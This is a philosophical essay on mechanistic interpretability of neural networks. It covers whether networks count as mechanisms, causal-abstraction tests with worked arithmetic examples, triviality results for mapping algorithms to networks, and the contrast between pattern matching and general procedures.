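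The team also tested the rival explanation that the units respond to particular curved objects and not to curves in general. They showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the units responded to all of them. One researcher then set the weights of a blank network by hand so that it followed the same steps. Its curve units responded to test pictures much as the trained ones did.

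Recomposition is the most convincing evidence, because a mistaken account of the steps would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. The case shows that training can give a network working parts that nobody designed. The case was favourable, though, because many of the relevant units each respond to one recognisable shape. Units that each serve several unrelated purposes would have been much harder to sort into families.

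Kästner and Crook consider the objection that this approach can't work for a model such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They reply that researchers don't have to examine every parameter, because patterns recur and one description may cover many units. This is a good reply if the patterns do recur, which researchers can only find out by examining the model.

Identifying a network's parts can help explain and predict its mistakes. The image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these units makes it easy to explain the mistake and possible to predict similar ones with other labels.

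According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parts of a mechanism may be spread out, and localisation (assigning each task to its own small region) is a rule of thumb that scientists sometimes have to abandon. A direction across a thousand units can be a working part even though it has no separate location. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) holds that the more an AI system supports localisation, the greater its mechanistic interpretability. This is plausible as a claim about how easily people can find a mechanism, but it would be wrong as a claim about whether one exists.

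### Testing whether a part is relevant

In 2007, Craver proposed a test that separates a mechanism's working parts from background conditions, such as the power supply a language model needs to add numbers. A component belongs to the mechanism if it lies inside the system and experiments show two effects. Changing the component must change the system's capacity, and starting or stopping the exercise of that capacity must change the component's activity.

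If a group of units helps a model to add, switching the group off should impair the model's addition, and giving the model sums instead of poems should change what the group does. The power supply passes the first test, since cutting the power stops the model from adding, but it fails the second because it does much the same thing whether the model is adding or writing poems. Other units may become active whenever the text contains digits, but they fail the first test if switching them off leaves the sums correct.

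Passing the test is sufficient for relevance but not necessary. Craver himself discusses parts that seem relevant but fail it. A part with a backup could easily fail, since removing it may make no visible difference.

Other philosophers have raised a more basic difficulty. The concept of intervention comes from theories of causation, which treat a cause and its effect as separate things, but a part is not separate from the whole. When a model adds, the activity of its units is the adding, so nobody can change the adding first and then wait for an effect on the units. In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich proposed solving this by counting a component as relevant if it is a causal link between the system's input and its output. The two experiments then test ordinary causal claims, one about the input's effect on the component and one about the component's effect on the output.

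This solution suits neural networks particularly well. The input is a text, the output is a list of probabilities, and researchers can record and change any activation in between. They rarely have such access to a brain. However, the test establishes only that a component matters, not what it does. It may also be too inclusive, since very many units probably make a tiny difference to any given output.

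### Every network is a mechanism of some kind

Every neural network is a mechanism by the minimal definition if we describe it unit by unit. This includes an untrained network with random weights, because its organised units are responsible for its output even when that output is nonsense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the explanation at this level the straightforward explanation. It is a complete record of the arithmetic for one input, and it amounts to a proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. Such a record exists for every network and every input, but it is usually far too long to be helpful, and it includes none of the concepts the network has learned.

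This creates a dilemma for Argument A, which holds that a network has no identifiable working parts and so is not mechanical. If units count as parts, the argument fails immediately. If they don't, the argument must be about parts at a level that explains some capacity. These parts would have to be far fewer than the units, each make a contribution that someone can describe, and together account for what the network can do. The mammal unit and the fish unit, which together gave the right answer for seventeen propositions about animals, are parts of this kind. Whether large trained networks have such parts is disputed, and no definition can settle it.

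Rabiza considers a different objection to calling networks mechanisms. A complete mechanistic explanation should include physical structure, but a network is usually a mathematical description that a computer simulates, and its units are not physical objects. Rabiza replies that a description of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out some structural details, and that computing systems can be mechanisms because of their functions, whatever they are made of.

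The word "sketch" blurs a useful distinction, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves it for descriptions with gaps that nobody can fill yet, and uses "schema" for abstract descriptions whose details are available. Engineers know how a chip multiplies, so leaving out the chip only makes an account a schema. Our account of a language model is a sketch because we don't know what most of its learned parts do, or even what they are.

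Some philosophers object that if nearly everything is a mechanism, calling something a mechanism is uninformative. Michael Silberstein, whom Hochstein quotes, applies this objection to the brain. He argues that features of the whole network of neurons constrain what its parts do, and that nobody can explain these features by dividing the brain into localised parts. In his view, mechanists must then either admit that their approach fails for much of the brain or widen the notion of mechanism until it is trivial.

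Hochstein replies that decomposition and localisation are methods for studying a system, not features of it, so widening the definition of a mechanism doesn't make them pointless. Saying that opium causes sleep gives a cause, but it is a poor explanation. An account of how its chemicals act on the body is a much better one, however broadly we define "mechanism". Hochstein also compares mechanisms with dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time. Virtually everything in nature is a dynamical system, but this doesn't make dynamical explanations empty, because most equations would describe a given system wrongly.

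Hochstein successfully defends mechanistic explanation, but also concedes that merely calling something a mechanism may tell us very little, and this applies to neural networks. Although people do the decomposing, their success depends partly on the system. We can explain the two flats separately because there is a thick wall between them. A version of Silberstein's worry about brains therefore survives Hochstein's reply. A trained network could be so interconnected, however we divided it, that no explanation by parts would be much shorter than the record of its arithmetic.

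### Whether there is one correct decomposition

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one right way to divide a network into parts. Researchers who look for these parts often write as if there were. Williams and colleagues quote one review of the field that refers to "the true, disentangled features" and another that describes the hope of carving networks "at their joints". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without regarding any one level as the real one. An activity that counts as simple at one level, such as the firing of a neuron, has its own mechanism at the level below, where channels in the cell's membrane open and close.

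Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite activations as sums of features from a large learned set. They find fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones, depending on choices the researcher makes, and nothing in the method determines which set is correct. Researchers who assume there is one true set will see this as a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different purposes to favour different decompositions. Someone who wants to detect deception may need to divide a network into different parts than someone who wants to know why it handles new cases well.

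Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree. They hold that a network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over the representations it has learned. They call this the *ur-explanation* and say that it is unique and that the researcher's task is to extract it. On their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so getting the final answers right is not enough.

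Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the ur-explanation by adapting an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam argued that scientific theories predict new observations so successfully that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly infer from neural networks' success on new inputs that the networks' internal structures correspond at least roughly to structures in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations of the networks. It would be a remarkable coincidence, they argue, for an explanation to be badly wrong if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and interventions confirm its account of what those activations represent.

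This is a good reason to expect some structure in a network that generalises, but it doesn't show that only one description can capture that structure, because the network's success would be just as unsurprising if several descriptions were accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purpose and existing concepts. They also allow that some ur-explanations may consist of memorised answers or collections of faulty rules of thumb, so a network can contain an explanation without reasoning well.

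The two positions are closer than they look. We can correctly describe how a pocket calculator adds 27 and 48 as a series of steps on columns of digits, or as a much longer series of operations by individual switches. But it would be false to say that the calculator looks up the answer in a table, and anyone could show this by changing the relevant circuits. A system can therefore have several good decompositions, but not every decomposition is good, because the effects of interventions don't depend on anyone's purposes.

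This dispute doesn't support Argument A, which would require a capacity for which no decomposition works. A capacity with two useful decompositions has identifiable parts under either one.

### What counts as evidence for a mechanism

Researchers still disagree about exactly what they are looking for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the history of neuroscience to separate several claims that researchers tend to conflate, each of which needs its own evidence.

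They begin by choosing parts, and they treat this choice as a hypothesis. Researchers can use the activity of many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to tell which task an animal is doing, even after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to the task. Someone who had looked only for selective neurons would have missed this. Single units can still be the right parts in other cases, and comparing neighbouring levels helps to show when they are.

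A probe can show that information is decodable from a network, but not that the network uses it. In human vision, researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers usually have to remove or alter it and check that later activations or the output change as expected.

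Even then, the *causal role* of the component may be unclear. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing at once. Permanently destroying the same region also disrupts the singing, but the bird recovers, so the region can't be indispensable for song. According to Hu and colleagues, the immediate effect is so large because the sudden silencing disturbs other circuits downstream. A researcher who had only silenced the region might have concluded that it produces the song.

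Ablation in a neural network can mislead in the same way, because later layers receive activations unlike those produced in training. It can also mislead in the opposite direction, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and deriving predictions that would fail if it did something else. If a component carries the one in addition, then removing it should make the model answer 65 instead of 75 to 27 + 48, but the model should still get 21 + 43 right, because that sum involves no carrying. If removing it turned both answers into nonsense, the component would matter for addition, but the result would count against the hypothesis that it carries the one.

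Knowing what each part does is not enough to know how the parts are *organised*. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on each side of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. These results suggest that either side can maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

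The remaining question is *invariance*, or what stays the same when conditions change. Two networks trained from different random starting weights may carry out the same steps with different units. A description of the steps would then apply to both networks, but a list of units would apply to only one. Such findings can lead researchers to reconsider their original choice of parts, so Hu and colleagues describe the process as a cycle rather than a checklist. They add that every conclusion depends on how researchers make their measurements. For example, the results of activation patching can change depending on how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use to measure the effect.

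## When a physical system counts as computing

If we say that a component of a network carries the one in addition, we are making a claim about what it computes. This is a stronger claim than saying that a computer runs the network, or that the component is a working part, since many working parts, such as heart valves, compute nothing. In Argument B, the conclusion about what the network does rests on the computer's arithmetic, so we need to know what makes a description such as "this network adds" or "this network looks up answers" true.

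### Turing's clerk and Gandy's machines

In 1936, Alan Turing analysed what a human "computer", a clerk who calculated for a living, can work out by following rules. He imagined the clerk writing symbols on paper divided into squares. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, because some symbols in an infinite set would look almost identical, and can take in only a few squares at a glance. Turing also assumed that the work involves only finitely many states of mind. At each step, the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine whether the clerk changes a symbol, moves to nearby squares or enters a new state of mind. A machine with a tape and a finite list of internal states can copy each of these steps, so Turing concluded that it can calculate anything the clerk can.

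To add two numbers in columns, the clerk needs only two states, "nothing to carry" and "carry one". For each state and each pair of digits, an instruction gives the digit to write and the next state. For example, if the clerk has nothing to carry and reads 7 and 8, the instruction is to write 5 and switch to "carry one". With 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 instructions, plus a rule for when the digits run out, the clerk can add numbers of any length.

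Unlike the clerk, a machine can change many parts at once. Turing's former student Robin Gandy therefore published an analysis in 1980 of machines that move in distinct steps, with each state determining the next. He assumed that their parts come in a limited number of kinds and that each part responds only to its immediate surroundings, because parts can't be arbitrarily small and signals can't travel arbitrarily fast. Gandy proved that Turing's machines can calculate anything that any machine that fits these assumptions can. He excluded analogue devices, whose states vary continuously.

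Running a neural network on a digital computer is an effective procedure by either analysis. The computer stores each weight to a fixed number of digits, and the program specifies every multiplication and addition. The units in a layer can all change at once, as in Gandy's machines, but a clerk could also calculate them one by one, then roll dice if the program picks a token at random. At ten seconds per multiplication, a model with ten billion weights would take the clerk about 3,200 years per token.

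However, the clerk's instructions would only cover how to run the network. Given the text "2 + 2 =", the clerk would look up a list of numbers for each token and multiply them by the weights, but would never reach an instruction to add 2 and 2. The clerk would use the same instructions and weights for a question about Paris, and might not notice the difference. The procedure therefore doesn't settle whether the network adds or retrieves a stored answer.

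### Watt's governor

Some machines don't follow a procedure. In the 1780s, James Watt used a centrifugal governor to keep the speed of a steam engine steady. The engine turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with heavy balls hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

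If the arms have length *l* and the spindle turns at Ω radians per second, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = *g* / (*l*Ω²)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With arms 0.4 metres long, a spindle turning at 7 radians per second holds them at 60 degrees. If a heavier load slows it to 6, they drop to about 47 degrees and let in more steam.

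In 1995, van Gelder compared this device with a governor that an engineer might design by dividing the task into steps:

1. Measure the engine's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed, and return to step 1 if they match.
3. Measure the steam pressure.
4. Calculate the change in pressure needed.
5. Calculate how far to move the valve.
6. Move the valve and return to step 1.

Both devices control the engine, but van Gelder argued that only the step-by-step governor computes. Watt's governor has no symbols and no sequence of operations. Its arms and the engine's speed continuously affect each other. Van Gelder suggested that human cognition may work more like Watt's governor, in which case equations for continuous change would explain it better than a program would.

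William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve's response depends on that angle. His reply is plausible under the three conditions for representation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The angle carries information about the speed, the governor uses that information, and the angle can misrepresent the speed. For example, if rust holds the arms down, the valve stays open as if the engine were running slowly. But representing a quantity isn't the same as carrying out a procedure on it, so Bechtel could be right about the arms even if the governor doesn't compute.

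The governor, like a clock, is mechanical in the causal, structural and engineered senses, although it follows no instructions. But it is a poor model of a transformer. A transformer works in discrete steps, layer by layer and token by token, and its later layers don't affect the earlier ones while it processes a token.

### Why a wall does not run a word processor

A simple account of computation, which Geiger, Harding and Icard trace to Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, requires only a mapping. On this account, a physical system carries out a computation if someone can pair its states with the states of a computational model so that the two sequences of states match.

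This account is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a stone in the sun warms from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 degrees, and a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we pair 10 and 12 degrees with A, and 11 and 13 with B, the stone counts as running the program. With a different pairing, it would count as running another program of the same length. Putnam himself used this kind of argument against the account in 1988. At about the same time, John Searle argued that the wall behind him would count as running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program.

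David Chalmers answered these *triviality arguments* by adding causal requirements. The match must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If the program had started in state B, it would have moved to A, but the pairing doesn't cover what the stone would have done if it had started at another temperature. Chalmers also described a computation's state as a list of separate values. Each value must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror the relations between the values. A pocket calculator meets this requirement because changing the digit stored in one circuit changes the total according to the rules of addition.

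On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system must also be a mechanism whose function is to transform its inputs by a rule that doesn't depend on the physical material that carries them. Beads, gears and voltages can all carry the same digits, so an abacus and a chip can do the same sum. A wall has no such function. Watt's governor doesn't either, because its function is to control an engine's speed using steam, and nothing else could take the place of the engine or the steam.

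In 2008, Piccinini argued that some neural networks compute and others don't. By "compute" he meant digital computation, which turns strings of digits into other strings by a rule. Networks of logic gates do this through a series of smaller digital computations, as ordinary computers do. Other networks also turn digits into digits, but their computations don't divide into smaller digital ones. Networks whose inputs and outputs vary continuously don't compute in this sense, and he thought brains may well belong to this group. A language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary and helps choose the next one, so it seems to compute by Piccinini's standard. That doesn't tell us which smaller computations it performs, if any.

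Chalmers's account is more useful for answering that question because it gives us something to look for, namely parts that affect each other as the steps of an algorithm do. But it is hard to apply to a trained network because we don't have a list of parts to match with the steps.

### Testing whether a network computes a + b

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed an experiment to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable depends on earlier ones. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the algorithm have effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the network.

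Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. To test this, a researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies the activations that supposedly hold *a* + *b* into a run on another input, the base. This is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the hypothesized algorithm predicts the exact result. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

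One such swap proves little. In this example, each number in the source is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base, so the answer would also be 12 if the swapped activations held *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*. The source (4, 7, 9) is more informative, because the three hypotheses then predict different answers: 14 for *a* + *b*, 17 for *b* + *c* and 15 for *a* + *c*. The full definition requires a match for every pair of inputs:

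network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap

If *a*, *b* and *c* are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs. Researchers usually test a sample and report the proportion that match, known as *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The place that holds *a* + *b* doesn't have to be a unit. Consider a small network with two hidden units:

- unit 1 = 2(*a* + *b*) − *c*
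- unit 2 = (*a* + *b*) + 2*c*
- output = 0.2 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2

The output is always *a* + *b* + *c*, but each hidden unit mixes *a* + *b* with *c*. The direction (2, 1) encodes *a* + *b*, and the direction (−1, 2) encodes *c*. These directions are at right angles, as in the rotated code for red and square. The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps different parts of the hidden layer from the source (4, 7, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3).

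| What the researcher swaps | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Unit 1 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 29 | 18 |
| The amount along (2, 1) | 19 | 17 | 14 |

Only the last swap gives the 14 that the hypothesis predicts, and the same swap works for every other pair of inputs. The network therefore computes *a* + *b* on the way to its answer, although neither unit holds that sum. It doesn't compute *b* + *c* in this layer, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations even though *b* + *c* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

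*Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes swaps of this kind in its general theory and calls them distributed interchange interventions. Because nobody knows the right direction in a trained network in advance, a method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations that makes the swaps match the algorithm as often as possible.

Such a rotation was needed to analyze a network trained on a task that psychologists use to test abstract thinking in infants and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Geiger and others, in earlier work, could not match the algorithm's two checks with groups of units in the network, but found both checks after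 rotating the activations.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested the three-number sum on a real language model, the twelve-layer GPT-2 small, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could find *a*, *b* and *c* separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum passed every test. The sum *a* + *b* fitted better than *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*, probably because the model reads from left to right and can combine *a* and *b* before it reaches *c*.

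Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several algorithms and apply each one only to the inputs it fits. This makes the description more accurate but leaves some inputs with no explanation beyond the answer itself. An algorithm whose only intermediate step is the complete total passed the test at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches the total.

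A network can also fail the test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with several words like "every" and "no". One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time and partly matched an algorithm that works out the relation between phrases and combines the results. The other, an older type of network called an LSTM, was right 46% of the time and didn't match the algorithm.

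### When any algorithm fits any network

These tests allow a researcher to rotate the activations before looking for the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the researcher may transform them in any reversible way, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five conditions:

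- The possible inputs can form a list, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly speaking, if the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can assign them whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap of intermediate values, the map can convert the result into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only supplies the input and outputs the answer.

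The second condition fails in the small network with two hidden units, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations. The condition is more realistic for transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets it if its numbers have unlimited precision.

In their experiments, the matches appeared even when the network could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. Complicated maps matched it perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. Such maps also matched it very well to a model with 410 million weights at every stage of training, although the model only began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps.

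Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Chalmers's requirements don't block it, because the match covers interventions as well as the ordinary course of events. The theorem is equally a problem for both sides of the debate about reasoning. If unrestricted maps were allowed as evidence, someone could match a network to a logical algorithm to show that it reasons, and someone else could match the same network to a lookup algorithm to show that it merely looks up answers.

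### Many explanations of one small network

Even with much tighter limits on the maps, several explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks so that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Different combinations of logic gates can compute XOR, such as "at least one is true, but not both" and "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first".

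Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 possible interpretations as logic gates. They then took two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for each in the network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the units.

The function a unit computes can depend on how we interpret its activation. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "true", the unit computes "at least one". If we count only 2 as "true", it computes "both", and nothing in the unit gives us a reason to prefer either interpretation.

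When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after about four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

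Méloux and colleagues call such explanations incompatible, but many of them may be true together. If two parts of a network can each compute XOR alone, the network may contain a spare, like an aircraft with two navigation systems. In the example of the unit that adds, "at least one" and "both" each describe only part of what the unit does, and its full behaviour is clear. The results are a stronger objection to researchers who find one circuit that passes the tests and call it *the* mechanism.

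It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to language models. Researchers can search very small networks exhaustively, but these networks do such simple tasks that many algorithms fit. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would. They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which have different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

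### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. One reason for this restriction is that a unit can extract a quantity that lies along a direction with one weighted sum. If only a deep, complicated map can extract a quantity, the next layer has no easy way to use it. The results of Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support. In the model with 410 million weights, rotations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the quality of the match roughly followed how well the model performed the task.

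Allowing only rotations, however, misses codes that some networks use. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, where a vector's direction stores which symbol it is and its size stores the symbol's place in the sequence. But with no restriction, a researcher would find algorithms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to choose a limit.

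Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can join two unrelated directions into one apparent variable. Suppose a language model has one activation, *n*, for grammatical number. The next verb is "are" if *n* is positive and "is" if *n* is negative. Another activation, *g*, is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", but no later part of the model uses *g*. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for each.

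A researcher can describe the same two activations by two new numbers, *p* = *g* and *q* = *n* − *g*. This map is linear and reversible, since *n* = *p* + *q*. For "the man", *p* is −1 and *q* is 0. If the researcher changes *p* to 1, its value for "the woman", and leaves *q* alone, *n* becomes 1 and the model continues with "are". The model has no rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, but the swap makes it look as if it does because the map itself connects gender and number.

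Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this false rule in the language model Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They then looked in Llama 3.1 8B for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The model gets more than 99% of such sums right. For the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is", swapping in the carry value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not reliably produced this change, but the slightly more flexible maps did.

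Further tests showed that the apparent carry variable was probably another false connection. Removing the two directions that the map used reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated. But the researchers could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry from the ones column would not do. The experiment therefore didn't find a carry variable in Llama, though one may still exist.

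Sutter, Yao and colleagues also describe a genuine variable, which a model uses to make verbs agree with singular or plural subjects. Without any intervention, the activations for plural subjects lie in the region that produces plural verbs. In the false cases, the activations for all ordinary inputs lie on the same side of the boundary, and only the intervention moves one to the other side. Checking where ordinary inputs lie can therefore reveal some mistakes that measuring the accuracy of the swaps would miss.

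### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense. The map gives someone control over the network, at least in principle. But they say that not every implementation is explanatory. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried.

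They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two pairs match when one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. Suppose the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or at least too broad.

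The same standard applies to networks. On a task of completing sentences with names, the complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues tested worked for the names used to fit them, but their accuracy was low on new names. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict when a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

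One difficult case is a circuit for the matching task in which one part checks the first pair and another produces the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair. But the first check and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a suitable map can recover the missing check from them, and interventions through that map have the right effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this circuit also implements the algorithm, and that our reluctance to say so comes from our expectations about explanation. The circuit would not meet Davies's stricter condition for tacit knowledge, because it has no single internal state that helps to cause all the answers that depend on the second check.

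The stricter answer seems better for deciding what a network's working parts are. Someone who repairs or retrains the circuit needs to know that the second check has no separate location in it. The two descriptions may be equally useful to someone who only wants to control the circuit's current answers.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state exactly which causal claim their evidence supports. It uses three levels of claim from Judea Pearl's work and illustrates them with a model that refuses harmful requests. Predicting refusals from some activations with a probe shows only a correlation. Making refusals more common by changing the activations shows an average effect on the prompts tested. It is harder to show that a particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards would have been refused if the activations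 had been different, because this also requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could suggest more than the methods had shown. They judged the claims by the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure measures how researchers word their claims, not how many findings are false. A common example is concluding that a circuit is the mechanism for a behaviour because changing the circuit changes the behaviour, even though backup circuits might also produce it.

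Experiments usually leave several explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. Sometimes the differences between them are harmless. In the network with two hidden units, a variable equal to *a* + *b* and another equal to 5(*a* + *b*) pass exactly the same swap tests, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can connect the same network to the same algorithm, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes of representation preserve such a connection.

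The difference between adding by columns and looking up a stored sum matters because the two methods fail differently. A system that adds by columns would get many sums wrong if it lost the ability to carry, while losing one entry from a table of stored sums would affect only that sum.

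## What pattern matching is and what it is contrasted with

Adding by columns and looking up a stored sum lie at opposite ends of a range, and people who say that a network only matches patterns may have almost any part of it in mind. Suppose several machines have learned to add from a large collection of solved sums with numbers up to 99, and that 27 + 48 isn't in the collection. The machines might work in any of these ways:

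- A *lookup table* has nothing to return if an input has no entry.
- *Word-sequence statistics* record which words tend to follow which. If a whole sequence is new, the machine falls back on the end of it, such as "48 =", and gives the number that most often came next.
- *Similarity to stored cases* means finding the solved sums nearest to the new one and averaging their answers.
- A *heuristic* is a rule of limited scope that gives the right answer for some inputs and not for others. One heuristic for addition is to add the digits in each column, write down the last digit of each result and never carry.
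- A *general procedure*, such as adding by columns and carrying, works for every input of a certain kind.

| Machine | 27 + 48 | 270 + 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No answer | No answer |
| Word-sequence statistics | Whichever number most often followed "48 =" | A guess at some common number |
| Similarity to stored cases | 75, the average of 26 + 48 and 28 + 48 | About 198, because 99 + 99 is the nearest case |
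| Heuristic | 65 | 650 |
| General procedure | 75 | 750 |

One right answer to a new sum proves little, because averaging the answers to neighbouring sums also gives 75. We can tell the two machines apart by testing them on larger numbers and looking at the kind of errors they make. The heuristic gets only 30% of the sums up to 99 + 99 right, and all its errors are in sums that need a carry.

The boundaries are less clear than the list suggests. Turing's clerk, who adds by columns, also looks up instructions in a table. The procedure is general because the clerk uses the same 200 instructions for every column and remembers the carry. Similarity is even harder to define, because it depends on how the machine compares cases. If it compares sums by their totals, the nearest case to 27 + 48 might be 30 + 45, and the answer is always right, but the machine has to add to make the comparison.

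### Block's table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme lookup table. Programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and replies with the second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

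The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He compared it to a man who seems to be a genius while playing chess against two grandmasters at once, but is copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, not its inner process. Both sides agree that the machine isn't intelligent, so if a language model were a table of this kind, the critics would have a strong case.

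No real network can be one, because the table would be too large. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block accepted this because he only needed the machine to be logically possible.

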